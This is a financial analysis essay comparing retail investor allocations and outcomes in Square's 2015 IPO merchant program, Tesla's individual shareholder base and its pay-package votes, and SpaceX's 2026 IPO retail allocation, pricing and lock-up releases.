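Square's IPO went badly by the standards of its earlier investors. Renaissance Capital's *Jack Dorsey's Square sets terms for $324 million IPO* (2015) estimated that Square would raise $324 million and be worth $4.4 billion at the middle of its proposed range of $11 to $13 a share. On 18 November, the company and its banks priced the shares at only $9. *Square IPO Summary*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that Square raised $243 million at a valuation of about $3.2 billion, down from $6 billion in its last private round.

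Investors in that round had paid $15.46 a share, so the IPO price of $9 was 42% lower. Fortune (2015) reported that they would receive extra shares to help make up for the difference. Square later recorded these shares as a $32 million dividend, more than two and a half times the value of the entire merchant block. The merchants had no such protection, but they hardly needed it because they bought at the lower IPO price.

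Square's shares closed their first day of trading at $13.07, 45% above the IPO price (Fortune, 2015). Square would have raised about $104 million more if the 25.65 million shares that the company itself sold had been priced at that level. Analysts quoted by Lincoln Daily News thought that investors wary of Square's valuation had waited for trading to begin, and that the low price then set off a rush to buy.

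The gain didn't last. By 24 November, the underwriters had bought the extra 4.05 million shares under their over-allotment option, and the stock was between $11 and $12 (Fortune, 2015). On 29 January 2016 it was at $8.77 (Fortune, 2016), slightly below the offer price, but by 5 May it was nearly 50% above the offer price (Fortune, 2016). Merchants could sell throughout these months, while Square's employees and earlier investors were under a 180-day lock-up. Merchants who kept their shares for years did very well, since the price passed $250 in 2021.

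Whether the merchants made money in the short run depended on which week they sold. They were luckier than Vonage's customers, but Square had not planned to give them a low price. It had hoped to charge them at least $11 a share, and on several days that winter the stock traded below that.

### How much the merchants bought

Square wrote in its *Q4 2015 Shareholder Letter*, published in March 2016, that "over 14,000" sellers had bought shares at the IPO price. It did not say how many shares they bought or how many other people had tried to buy.

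The 14,000 sellers bought an average of at most about 96 shares each, for about $870. That assumes they took the whole block, but Square Cash users could also buy from it, and any unclaimed shares went to the general public. Since the minimum purchase was $100, the sellers spent between $1.4 million and $12.15 million in total.

The $870 average also covers a wide range of purchases. Trusted Insight (2015) carried the opening of a news story about Tushar and Leena Bajaj, a couple who had traded stocks for years but had never been able to buy into an IPO. They put in about $2,500, and 28 days later their shares were worth about $3,500. Several buyers must have spent well under $870 for each one who spent as much as the Bajajs.

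The sale to merchants was small relative to Square. The 14,000 merchants were about 0.7% of its two million sellers. The reserved shares made up 5% of the basic offering, 4.3% of the total after the underwriters used their option to buy more shares (Square, 2015), and less than 0.4% of the company. The bank clients who bought OpenAI stock in March 2026 spent about 250 times what all the reserved shares were worth.

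Fewer than one in a hundred sellers bought shares, but it is hard to judge demand from that figure. If the block sold out in the first few days, many more sellers may have wanted shares. If it didn't sell out, most sellers were not interested. Square's published figures are consistent with both possibilities.

### Friar's part in it

Friar had been Square's finance chief since 2012, after working at Salesforce and spending more than a decade at Goldman Sachs. In a later Y Combinator talk, *The Job of a CFO at a Scaling Company*, she said she had been on the founding team of Square Capital, which advanced cash to sellers, and that customer support reported to her. She therefore knew the merchants, and as finance chief she also shared legal responsibility for the registration statement that described the program.

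It is unclear whether the program was Friar's idea, but Dorsey was its public face. His charity supplied the shares, and he promoted the program in a video on LOYAL3's website. In the video, which Square also had to file, he said the company wanted to share its offering with its sellers "in the spirit of leveling the playing field" (Square, 2015). The email gave much the same reason, inclusion. Friar made a similar fairness argument for OpenAI in 2026, but Square did not claim that owning shares would make merchants trust it more.

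Friar said little about the program at the time. On the first morning of trading she gave a long interview to Fortune's Dan Primack (Primack, 2015, *Square CFO Sarah Friar*). She defended the decision to go public at $9, saying "we can't time the market", and would not say she regretted leaving money on the table. She described standing beside a seller at the stock exchange, but the conversation she recounted was about a cash advance. When she said "we're all owners", she meant Square's employees. In the Y Combinator talk she discussed the IPO again, including her warning to staff that it would feel awful, but did not mention the merchants' shares.

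Square made its sellers part of the IPO's publicity. It set up a small market for local vendors outside the exchange and hung a banner with hundreds of sellers' logos above the words "the neighborhood is going public", a slogan the company recalled years later in *See You in the Neighborhood*. Selling shares to merchants fitted that message, and it cost the company very little because the stock came from Dorsey's fund.

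### Sellers on the earnings call

Square did make one change for its new shareholders. In the March 2016 letter, it invited them to ask questions on its earnings call, the quarterly conference call on which managers usually take questions only from professional analysts. Square's *Q4 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2016) lists nine analysts and two people from small businesses, Thomas Kidwell of MDR Solutions and Bristol Maryott of Jala Studio, as questioners.

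Square continued to invite questions from merchants on its earnings calls in 2016. On the first-quarter call, the head of investor relations, Jason Lee, promised to take questions from "our seller shareholders", and he used the same phrase on the second-quarter call. On the third-quarter call the wording changed to "our sellers". Square may have opened the invitation to every merchant, or the change may not have been significant. Square's *Q4 FY2016 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017) shows that a small business, PREP Cosmetics, was still among the questioners in February 2017.

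Most listed companies don't extend this courtesy to small shareholders, but Square did so on at least five calls. One or two questioners a quarter are too few to show what the other 14,000 did, however. There is no published evidence that the merchants who bought shares kept them longer than other investors, or that they stayed with Square longer or processed more payments through it. Square's payment volume grew by 47% in the last quarter of 2015 and by 45% in the next, but the buyers were far too few to affect those figures noticeably.

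To measure the effect of buying shares, Square would have had to compare the buyers with similar sellers who received the same email but tried to buy too late. Comparing them with all other sellers would prove little, because people who invested $870 in their payments provider probably liked it already. Square had the payment records needed for the fairer comparison, and LOYAL3 had the list of buyers, but neither company appears to have published such a comparison.

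## How Tesla came to have so many individual shareholders

Tesla, the electric car company that Elon Musk runs, sold 13.3 million shares in its June 2010 IPO, which included a small program for customers. Individuals now own more than a billion Tesla shares, and they bought nearly all of them from other investors on the stock exchange at the market price. Tesla is known for this retail shareholder base, meaning the individuals who own its stock at a given time. A company and its banks choose who gets shares in the IPO, but nobody chooses who belongs to the retail shareholder base.

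### The Roadster owners' shares

Tesla Motors' *Amendment No. 7 to Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2010), filed the day before trading began, describes a directed share program. The underwriters reserved up to 1.28 million shares for it, or 9.6% of the offering, compared with 5% at Square five years later. The program was open to business associates, directors, employees, employees' friends and relatives, and customers who had taken delivery of a Roadster, Tesla's first car. Tesla also planned to include Roadster owners abroad where local law allowed it, while Square, Airbnb and Reddit limited theirs to the United States. A 180-day lock-up applied to employees who bought through the program but not to customers.

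The program reserved a large percentage of the offering but covered few customers. Tesla had sold 1,063 Roadsters by the end of March 2010. If their owners had bought all the reserved shares, each would have bought about 1,200 for around $20,000, which is conceivable for people who had paid about $100,000 for a car. Tesla did not publish how many shares they bought.

Tesla's IPO raised $226 million at $17.00 a share, according to Renaissance Capital's *Tesla Motors prices IPO at $17.00, above the range* (2010). Physics Today's *Tesla Motors IPO raises $226.1 million, stock surges 41 percent* (2010) reports that the shares closed their first day at $23.89, up 41%. If the program sold out, its buyers were up a combined $8.8 million at that close.

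That offering can account for very little of what individuals own today. Tesla split its stock five for one in August 2020 and three for one in August 2022, so each IPO share has become 15. The 1.28 million reserved shares would now be 19.2 million, about 0.5% of the 3.75 billion shares that Tesla's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists as outstanding in January 2026. Even if individuals had bought all 13.3 million shares in 2010 and kept them, those shares would now be 5.3% of the company, while most estimates put individuals' actual holding at over a third.

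If Friar had the 2010 program in mind, Tesla is a precedent for reserving IPO shares for individual investors, though a tiny one. Its later popularity with small investors is not a precedent for reserving shares.

### How analysts estimate retail ownership

Tesla has no complete list of its individual shareholders because most investors hold shares through a broker, and the company's register shows the name of a central nominee instead of theirs. In *2024 Annual Stockholder Meeting*, Tesla described the people registered directly with its transfer agent, the firm that keeps the register, as "a minority of Tesla stockholders".

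Analysts therefore subtract the shares that institutions and insiders (directors, executives and sometimes very large holders) report owning from the total, and treat the remainder as retail. TipRanks, a financial data site, showed institutions with 50.83% of Tesla and insiders with 12.86% in data from around the spring of 2025, which left 36.31%. Tickergate's *Tesla Ownership* gave 38.14% by the same method. Tickergate calls this remainder "retail investors", but TipRanks more carefully labels it "public companies and individual investors".

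Some of the errors make the remainder too large. The SEC requires investment managers to report their holdings each quarter only if they control at least $100 million of American-listed stock. Smaller funds, many foreign ones, family trusts and ordinary companies that own Tesla shares may not report, so the retail figure can include their shares.

Other errors make the estimate of individual ownership too low. When a wealth manager runs someone's portfolio, that person's Tesla shares usually count as institutional. Short selling also inflates institutions' holdings, because a fund that lends a share to a short seller still counts as its owner, and so does the investor who buys it from the short seller. Shares that people own through index funds count as institutional too, though this is sensible if the aim is to find people who picked the stock themselves.

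Musk's stock options also make insider holdings hard to count. TipRanks puts insiders as a group at 12.86%, yet it lists a single insider with 715 million shares, or 20.5%. The 715 million presumably includes about 300 million shares that Musk had the right to buy under a 2018 award but did not yet own. Benzinga's *Tesla Ownership & Insider Activity* counts 713 million insider shares and puts institutions at only 32.6%, which leaves about 49% for all other holders, 13 percentage points more than TipRanks's figures leave. Benzinga's data are about a year newer, but much of the gap probably comes from how the two sites count.

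The most widely circulated figure comes from Bloomberg. *Tesla, the Stock of the Masses* (Root, 2025) reported in November 2025 that individuals owned about 41% of the Tesla stock available for trading, which excludes insiders' shares. If insiders held between 13% and 19% of Tesla, 41% of the tradable stock was between 33% and 36% of the whole company. In July 2025, Benzinga's *Elon Musk Wants 25% Voting Control In Tesla* had given 42% "of the company's shares", based on a post on X about Bloomberg's data. Either the post or the article had probably left out that the figure covered only tradable stock.

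A little over a third of all shares is therefore a reasonable but very uncertain estimate. That is high for such a big company. Benzinga reported that Tesla had a higher percentage of retail ownership than any other trillion-dollar company, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, but gave no figures for the others, so the size of the lead is unclear. Tickergate's average for retail ownership is 25.61% among companies that sell non-essential consumer goods and 58.70% among electric car stocks, the latter well above Tesla's. Many of those electric car companies are small and avoided by institutions, which can by itself make the retail percentage high.

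### Why individuals bought

Tesla had enthusiasts before it went public. By March 2010, about 2,200 people had paid a deposit of at least $5,000 for the Model S, which Tesla did not expect to build in volume until 2012. Some of them certainly bought the stock later, but Tesla does not publish how many of its drivers are shareholders.

Musk's personal following is better documented. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) described fans who "hang on Musk's every word" on X and analyze Tesla in online forums. Morningstar's *Tesla*, a note on the November 2025 shareholder vote, attributes many people's ownership to their belief in Musk's vision. These observers' judgments fit what shareholders write about themselves, though people who post about a stock are unlikely to be typical of its owners.

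Buying shares also became cheaper. In October 2019 the large American brokers followed the trading app Robinhood in ending commissions on stock trades. The 2020 split then cut the price of one Tesla share from more than $2,200 to less than $500. Tesla told its shareholders that the 2022 split would give employees more flexibility and make the stock more accessible to retail holders.

The effect is harder to establish. Several brokers already sold fractions of a share, so a person with $100 could buy Tesla stock whatever the share price. Commissions also fell for every stock, and Apple split its shares on the same day as Tesla in 2020. These changes may explain why individuals bought more stock in general, but they don't explain why individuals own more of Tesla than of Apple.

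Tesla's base of individual shareholders grew partly because individuals bought when others sold, as trading data show. Small investors made record purchases in December 2022, at the end of the stock's worst year, while Musk and various institutions were selling, according to Vanda Research figures reported by Fortune (2022). In March 2025, with the price falling again, individuals were net buyers for 13 trading days in a row and put in $8 billion, about 1% of Tesla's market value at the time, according to JPMorgan data reported by Fortune. Some of these buyers will have sold when the price recovered.

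The most likely cause of their loyalty is the rise in the stock price. Adjusted for splits, the IPO price of $17 is about $1.13, and the price in Benzinga's August 2026 data was $361.80, around 320 times as much. Many people who trusted Musk early became rich and told others. People who lost faith sold, so the remaining shareholders are more devoted than buyers as a whole.

### Questions, tours and automatic votes

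Tesla courts individual shareholders. Before each earnings call, they can post questions on the online platform Say, and managers answer some of them. Square had let one or two merchants a quarter do something similar. Tesla also held a draw for seats at its 2024 annual meeting, and Musk has promised to try to favor Tesla shareholders when his other companies go public.

Tesla's managers still choose which questions to answer. In July 2025 a holder representing 47,000 shares asked what the board was doing to distance Tesla from "the private actions of its CEO", a reference to Musk's involvement in politics. Fortune (2025) reported that executives did not address such questions on the call.

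Tesla needs these shareholders most when it holds a vote. Individuals own an unusually large part of the company but "often do not vote", as Free Malaysia Today's *Tesla shareholders approve Musk’s US$56bil pay package* (2024) put it. Institutions nearly always vote, and many consult proxy advisers such as Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, which recommend how to vote. When proxy advisers oppose a company's proposals, the company can therefore gain a lot by persuading individual shareholders to vote.

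*Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026) reported in September that the SEC had cleared a program under which Tesla can automatically vote retail holders' shares as the board recommends. Holders presumably have to opt in, since Tesla's campaign website, *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* (2026), calls it a "Voluntary Retail Voting Program." Tesla then needs to ask them only once, and anyone who opts in and forgets about it becomes a reliable vote for the board.

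That could soon matter a great deal, because Tesla and SpaceX are discussing a merger, though they have not agreed on terms. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reports that any deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares. A share that nobody votes would therefore have the same effect as a vote against.

### The vote of June 2024

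In 2018 Tesla's shareholders approved an option award for Musk that was eventually worth about $56 billion. A Delaware judge voided it in January 2024 because Musk had improperly controlled the process. Tesla then asked shareholders to ratify it. ISS, Glass Lewis and CalPERS, California's public employees' pension fund, opposed the award as excessive.

The campaign was unusual for a shareholder vote, with a website on how to vote, regular letters from the board and tours of Tesla's factory for some of the investors who had voted (Roy, 2024, *Musk's small-investor army cheers approval of $56 billion Tesla pay package*). Small shareholders also campaigned. One of them, Alexandra Merz, urged people on X to vote, and the pressure led some banks and brokers outside the United States to let Tesla holders vote for the first time.

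According to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2024), 77% of the votes cast on 13 June were in favor of Musk's pay package, or 72% without the shares of Musk and his brother Kimbal, a director. The filing doesn't break down the votes by type of investor (Lincoln Daily News, *Tesla CEO Musk's pay package gets support from 77% of votes*). Musk wrote on X that about 90% of the retail investors who voted were in favor. Tesla may well have had the data to know this, but Musk had a financial interest in the vote.

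Based on a rough check of the totals in the filing, the award would probably have passed without any retail votes. Excluding the Musk brothers' shares, it won by 1,348 million votes to 529 million, a margin of 819 million. If 90% of individuals' votes were in favor, individuals would have had to cast more than a billion votes to supply that margin by themselves. They had about 1.1 billion if they held 40% of the shares that the Musks did not own, and many didn't vote. Customers had sent their brokers no instructions for 335 million shares, which brokers may vote on routine matters like the choice of auditor, but not on pay. BlackRock and Vanguard also supported the award, according to Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Ratify Musk's Option Grant* (2024).

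Individual shareholders probably decided another vote at the same meeting, on moving Tesla's legal home from Delaware to Texas. The proposal needed the votes of more than half of all outstanding shares and got 63%, only about 400 million votes more than required. If small shareholders had stayed away as they usually do, it could easily have failed.

The Delaware judge refused to give effect to the ratification, but the state's supreme court restored the award in December 2025 on other grounds.

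### The vote of November 2025

By then shareholders had approved a much larger award for Musk, worth up to $1 trillion if Tesla met certain targets. Before the vote, Tesla (2025) told them in a letter that the "fundamental question" was whether they wanted to keep him as chief executive. It also promoted the award with ads on Facebook, Instagram, X, Google and the streaming service Paramount+. Glass Lewis (2025) advised shareholders to vote against the award as "excessively dilutive", meaning that it would shrink other owners' percentage of the company too much.

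Support came to 76.7%, almost the same as in 2024. But Musk's own shares counted toward the result this time (Electrek, 2025), whereas in 2024 the board had also required a majority without them. In *Tesla's Shareholders Want Elon to Get Paid*, Ervine (2025) recalculates support without insiders' shares and gets 66.9%, which would still have been enough for the award to pass. That is about five points below the comparable figure for 2024, though the excluded groups differ slightly.

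Tesla again published no retail figure, but individuals may have influenced votes other than their own. The Edge Singapore reported that Schwab Asset Management, which runs funds for the broker Charles Schwab, pledged to back the award after prominent retail shareholders said on social media that they would move their money out of brokerages that opposed it. Schwab may have intended to vote yes anyway, but it had good reason to avoid annoying its millions of brokerage customers over one vote.

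### Patient capital or weak oversight

Musk's supporters see all this as shareholder democracy working properly. *Tesla's vote wasn't about pay* (Goodwin, 2026) argues that the owners, large and small, used their own judgment in 2025 instead of letting outside advisers decide for them. Individuals also bought shares in bad months of 2022 and 2025 while professionals were getting out, which supports the idea that small investors provide patient capital. Tesla raised about $12 billion by selling new shares in 2020 as its price soared, and enthusiastic small buyers may have helped it get good terms.

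Critics object that loyalty to Musk has replaced supervision of him. Ivan Frishberg of Amalgamated Bank, which voted against the 2024 ratification, told Reuters that Musk and Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, had "made this about CEO loyalty". Brad Lander, then New York City Comptroller, said in a statement that the board was more loyal to Musk than to the shareholders' interests (New York City Comptroller, 2025). The automatic voting program makes this worry more serious, because it lets shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board without judging individual proposals.

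Small shareholders are only part of the reason oversight is weak. The biggest index fund managers also supported Musk in 2024. But at that year's meeting, shareholders passed two advisory proposals that the board opposed, one to cut directors' terms from three years to one and one to let simple majorities decide more questions. In 2025 Glass Lewis opposed two directors partly because a shareholder proposal had not been implemented. Shareholders approved Denholm's new term on 3 December 2026, and it runs until 2029.

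Tesla's record is ambiguous on whether retail holders cause the stock's wild swings, though they are also often blamed for them. Their buying during a fall should soften it, but their enthusiasm can first push the price so high that it has further to fall. Morningstar considered the shares overvalued in November 2025. In 2022 Tesla lost about 65% of its value, as there were too few loyal buyers to offset selling by other investors.

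### What a company can copy at its IPO

A company going public could easily repeat Tesla's 2010 program on a much larger scale. It could also take shareholders' questions on earnings calls, keep the price of one share low and advertise before votes. These measures are inexpensive, and most can wait until after the listing. But Tesla attracted individual investors without a large retail allocation, and its history gives no evidence that a large allocation would have brought them in sooner or kept them longer.

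No company can arrange a 320-fold rise like Tesla's, and a high valuation at the IPO makes it harder to come close. Tesla was worth about $1.6 billion at its offer price of $17. A company that lists at $1 trillion would have to reach $320 trillion to match that rise, more than all the world's listed companies are worth. Its first individual shareholders may be just as keen on the product, but they can't expect the same reward for keeping their shares.

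How much a company gains from loyal small shareholders also depends on its voting rules. Tesla Motors went public with one vote per share, and Musk has never held a majority, so he has had to seek other shareholders' votes. A founder whose special shares carry most of the votes can win shareholder votes without the support of small holders.

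## SpaceX's retail allocation: the plan and the result

SpaceX is the only one of Friar's three precedents that sold a large part of its IPO to the general public at the offer price. When she cited it on 8 April 2026, SpaceX was two months from listing and had not published a registration statement. The press reported that individuals might get up to 30% of the shares. They got about 20%, at $135 a share. The stock closed at $132.01 on 4 December.

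SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, also runs the Starlink satellite internet service. In February 2026 it bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which owned the social network X. SpaceX therefore had many customers it could have favored, as Square favored its merchants. Starlink alone had 10.3 million subscribers in March, according to Quartr's *Space Exploration Technologies (SPCX) Registration filing summary*. But SpaceX set no shares aside for subscribers or X users, who had to apply through a broker like everyone else.

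### The reported 30% and Musk's promise

SpaceX could change its planned 30% allocation to individuals. Its amended registration statement of 3 June, *S-1/A#2*, names the brokers that would sell to individuals, but the underwriting section gives no percentage for them. SpaceX and its banks could therefore wait for the orders before deciding how much individuals would get.

Musk had promised in 2024 that Tesla shareholders would have priority if his other companies went public, adding "Loyalty deserves loyalty". The promise mattered to many people, since individuals own more than a billion Tesla shares.

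SpaceX does not appear to have kept that promise in any formal way. The underwriting section gives Tesla shareholders no priority in either the sale through brokers or the block for people chosen by SpaceX's executives. The executives could have chosen some Tesla shareholders for that block, but that would have been a favor to a few people. The brokers told Bloomberg that every eligible customer who applied got some stock, so customers did not need to own Tesla shares to get any.

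SpaceX could have given Tesla's individual shareholders priority by asking brokers to fill their requests first. Tesla can't identify most of these shareholders, but their brokers can. Even if the whole retail allocation had gone to them, however, they would have received only about one SpaceX share for every 12 Tesla shares they owned.

### Buying through an American broker

SpaceX sold shares to American individuals through five online brokerage platforms. Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood and SoFi joined the offering as "selling group members", brokers that sell IPO shares to their customers without underwriting the deal. The fifth, E*TRADE, belongs to Morgan Stanley, one of the underwriters. SpaceX promised that customers of these platforms would buy at the same price and time as institutions.

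Each broker set its own terms, including eligibility. Customers had to pass the usual check for restricted persons and could withdraw their requests at least until the registration took effect on 11 June.

Individuals could request SpaceX shares knowing what they would cost, an advantage IPO investors rarely get. The cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, still had blanks for a price range. Three days later, SpaceX was offering its shares at a fixed price of $135 each.

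The fixed price also meant that heavy demand could not raise what buyers paid, whereas demand pushed Anthropic's share price above its range in November. SpaceX and its banks dealt with the excess demand only by giving buyers fewer shares than they had requested, which kept the price lower for those who got shares.

The underwriters could also sell shares directly to individuals, outside the five platforms. Many of those buyers were presumably wealthy clients of large banks, like the people who bought OpenAI stock in March. Press reports of a 20% "retail" allocation probably include them, in which case customers of online brokers got less than 20%.

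### Rules against quick resale

SpaceX did not impose a lock-up on individuals who bought in the IPO. They could legally sell on the first morning.

Their brokers had reasons to discourage "flipping", the quick resale of IPO shares. Companies and underwriters dislike it, and a broker whose customers flip may get fewer shares in the next offering. Retail brokers therefore commonly bar customers who sell within a set period, often about 30 days, from buying in other IPOs for some time, though the customers keep any profit from the sale.

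Customers who held their SpaceX shares to stay in good standing under such a rule would have missed almost all of the stock's early gain. The stock had its highest close on 16 June, its third day of trading. A 30-day period starting on the first day of trading would have ended on 12 July, and by 14 July the price had fallen to about $136. A customer with ten shares could have made $764 by selling at the highest close, and few people would expect access to the next few IPOs to be worth that much.

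### Offers in other countries

SpaceX also sold shares to individuals abroad, which required several separate arrangements. The announcement of the offer price, SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), lists most of them:

| Where | How individuals could buy |
|---|---|
| Germany, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden | Under a European prospectus that BaFin, the German regulator, approved |
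| Switzerland | Under the same European prospectus, which SpaceX deposited with a Swiss office |
| Japan | Through Mizuho, Rakuten and SBI, under a Japanese registration statement |
| Australia | By application form, under an Australian prospectus |
| Canada | Under a prospectus filed with the provinces and territories |
| United Kingdom | Through brokers connected to an online public offer platform |

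SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) capped the European offer at 55,555,555 shares, worth $7.5 billion, or a tenth of the basic offering. European investors may have received far fewer shares.

The British offer is the best documented because SpaceX had to file its terms with the SEC. According to SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* on the UK retail offer (2026), the financial firm Marex ran the platform, which only brokers could use. Applicants had to live and pay tax in the United Kingdom and be clients of one of these brokers, some of which accepted only existing clients. Each broker set its own minimum and closing time. Applications opened on 4 June and closed by 10 June.

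British savers could hold the shares in tax-free savings accounts and personal pensions, including the versions for children. But the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, approved neither the American prospectus nor Marex's shorter summary of the offer, so they relied on the SEC's review and Marex's own checks. German savers had a prospectus that their national regulator had approved.

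This was a much larger effort than Square's email to merchants, and it took considerable legal work for buyers who might each get only a few shares. Anthropic nevertheless sold shares to individuals in the same countries five months later, through the same five American platforms.

### The block for employees and friends

SpaceX also had a directed share program, which Morgan Stanley ran. At SpaceX's request, the underwriters reserved up to 5% of the offered shares, at $135 each, for "certain employees" and people its executive officers selected at their discretion. SpaceX wrote that those people could include business contacts and the executives' friends and family.

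The 5% applies to shares "offered by this prospectus", according to the cover of the 1 June amendment. In the basic offering that was about 27.8 million shares, worth $3.75 billion. Some reports described the block as 5% of all SpaceX's outstanding shares, which cannot be right. SpaceX has more than 13 billion shares, and 5% of them would be over 650 million, more than it sold in the entire IPO.

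Shares bought through the program had no lock-up, so employees could sell them on the first day, while the shares they had earned over the years were still locked up. This exception did not apply to officers and directors. If participants bought the whole block, their combined gain at the end of the first day was about $720 million, nearly three times the most that Airbnb's hosts could have gained on their shares.

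This program is a poor model for selling shares to customers because SpaceX's executives chose the participants individually, while Square's sellers and Reddit's users qualified under published rules. It was a traditional friends-and-family program on a scale few companies could match.

It is unclear from the underwriting section whether this 5% counts toward the roughly 20% that individuals received. The section describes the directed program separately from the sale through brokers and states that directed shares reduce the number available to the general public, which is a reason to count the two separately. If the press figure of 20% includes the directed shares, and all of them were sold, other individuals got only about 15% of the offering, or $11.25 billion. If it excludes them, individuals and SpaceX's chosen buyers together got up to about 25%.

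### From 30% to 20%

SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares for $75 billion in the basic offering. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026) reported that retail investors worldwide received about 20% of the IPO. The table compares this result with the earlier plan, using figures for the basic offering.

| | Plan (30%) | Result (20%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 167 million | 111 million | 56 million |
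| Value at $135 | $22.5 billion | $15 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Gain at the first day's close | $4.3 billion | $2.9 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Loss at the close on 4 December | $500 million | $330 million | $170 million |

Individuals ordered more than $100 billion of shares, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX investors at US retail brokers got at least one IPO share* (2026), so on paper they could have bought the whole IPO. They got less than they had expected because institutions also placed large orders, and SpaceX and its banks gave some of the shares to them instead. The last row of the table shows that this cut later spared individuals as a group a small loss, though nobody could have known that in June.

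Individuals received about 15 cents' worth of stock for every dollar they requested. The figure would be about 17 cents if the 20% also applied to the over-allotment shares, and somewhat lower if orders were well above $100 billion. If SpaceX had kept to 30%, individuals would have received about 22 cents, so most of their requests would still have gone unfilled.

The $100 billion in orders probably overstates how much people wanted to invest, since investors who expect to receive fewer shares than they request tend to inflate their orders. Even if half of the total was exaggeration, individuals wanted more than three times what they got. These orders are better evidence of retail demand than OpenAI's sale to bank clients, because people of modest means could take part in SpaceX's offering.

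Bloomberg also reported that all eligible customers who applied through the five American platforms received at least one share. This minimum helped the smallest applicants, because filling exactly 15% of each request would have left someone who requested five shares with less than one. It also took up little of the retail allocation, since one share each for five million people would have been less than 5% of it.

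A customer who got one share at the offer price saved $15 compared with buying it when trading opened, so giving everyone a single share is a cheap way for a company to claim that everyone took part. The brokers decided how to divide the remaining shares, and the average allotment is not public, so it is unclear whether most customers got a meaningful investment or a token one.

### Two totals for the same IPO

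News reports give the size of the IPO as $75 billion, $85.7 billion or $86.2 billion. The $75 billion figure is for the basic offering. The underwriters also exercised their full option to buy another 83,333,333 shares (the over-allotment), which brought the total to 638,888,888 shares, or about $86.2 billion at $135 each.

The $85.7 billion is what SpaceX had left after the underwriting discount, the fee the banks keep from the sale. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) calls this amount "gross proceeds", but Quartr lists it as the expected net proceeds with the option fully used.

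The banks' underwriting discount was about $0.6 billion, or less than 1% of the basic offering. That was a very low rate for an IPO, though still a large sum. The banks charged nothing on the over-allotment shares.

### The price since June

SpaceX began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June. Space Daily's *SpaceX went public on Friday in the largest stock market debut* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $150 and reached about $176. They closed at $160.95, according to Multibagg AI, a stock data site. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) described relief across the stock market, which had risen that year on optimism about AI.

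The stock rose for two more trading days and closed at a record $211.39 on 16 June. On 15 July it fell to $134, below the offer price for the first time. The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) attributed the fall to investors taking profits, doubts about the valuation, and worries about interest rates and debt after SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds.

The price has since fallen further, recovered and fallen again. The table shows what investors would have gained or lost by keeping shares they bought at the offer price, in the first trades at $150, or at the end of the first day.

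| Date (2026) | Price | Bought at $135 | Bought at $150 | Bought at $160.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | $160.95 | +19% | +7% | 0% |
| 16 June | $211.39 | +57% | +41% | +31% |
| 15 July | $134 | −1% | −11% | −17% |
| 6 August | about $107 | −21% | −29% | −34% |
| 6 October | $171.92 | +27% | +15% | +7% |
| 30 October | $134.72 | −0.2% | −10% | −16% |
| 25 November | about $127 | −6% | −15% | −21% |
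| 4 December | $132.01 | −2% | −12% | −18% |

The August price is for a single large block of shares traded at the opening bell (Fortune, 2026). The prices for 6 October and 25 November come from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, and the 30 October price comes from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop* (2026). The most recent price comes from Carter's *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (2026).

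On 4 December, an investor who had received ten shares in the IPO for $1,350 was down about $30. One who had paid $1,500 for ten shares when trading opened was down $180, and one who had bought near the first day's high of $176 was down by a quarter.

Access to the offer price was therefore a benefit. Individuals who kept their allocated shares roughly broke even, while those who bought on the first day lost between 12% and 25%. But many people did both, and a small allocation could leave them with little protection from the high opening price. For example, a customer who requested 100 shares, received 15 and bought the other 85 at $150 paid an average of $147.75 and was down almost 11% by December.

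Individuals could also have done very well from the offering, since the share price was above $135 throughout the first month and again in early October. Whether they made money depended mostly on when they sold, as it had for Square's merchants.

### The lock-up releases

The lock-up on SpaceX's employees and earlier investors had 15 staggered release dates, by the count in Fortune (2026). Staggering is meant to prevent too many shares from reaching the market on one day.

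About 4.6 billion shares were under a 180-day lock-up with early releases. SpaceX set the percentages in its filing:

| Release | Part of these shares | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August, after second-quarter results | 20% | 0.9 billion |
| Five dates between 20 August and late October | 7% each | 0.3 billion each |
| Late October, after third-quarter results | 28% | 1.3 billion |
| 8 December | The remaining 17% | 0.8 billion |

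A further 10% would have become available in August if the stock had closed at $175.50 or more (30% above the offer price) on five of ten trading days. Carter reports that it closed below $135 on all ten, so those shares are part of the December release instead.

Another 7.8 billion shares are locked up into 2027. They include all of Musk's shares, which he may not sell until 366 days after the prospectus date. Some large shareholders agreed to restrictions that end in stages, the last after SpaceX reports its second-quarter 2027 results.

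The timing of these releases only partly fits the fall in the price. The stock first fell below $135 three weeks before any insider could sell under the schedule. Investors may have sold early in anticipation, since the filing had disclosed the schedule. On 6 August, the number of shares available for trading more than doubled, and the stock rose. Fortune described the event as far less dramatic than investors had feared. The released shares were 20% of those under the 180-day lock-up and only about 7% of the company, though Fortune put them at about 20% of the company.

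Two weeks later, 319 million more shares became available. The stock closed that week at $137, according to TIKR's *SpaceX Stock Drops Below IPO Price as Massive Insider Share Unlock Begins*. That was well above its level at the first release.

The October release gave the fears more support. About 1.3 billion shares became available, and the stock fell about 9% that day. But only 197 million shares traded that day, by Carter's figures, so holders sold at most 15% of the newly available shares on the exchange. Other factors were also pushing the price down. EconoTimes reported that Goldman Sachs's clients had become net sellers of a group of AI stocks around the end of October.

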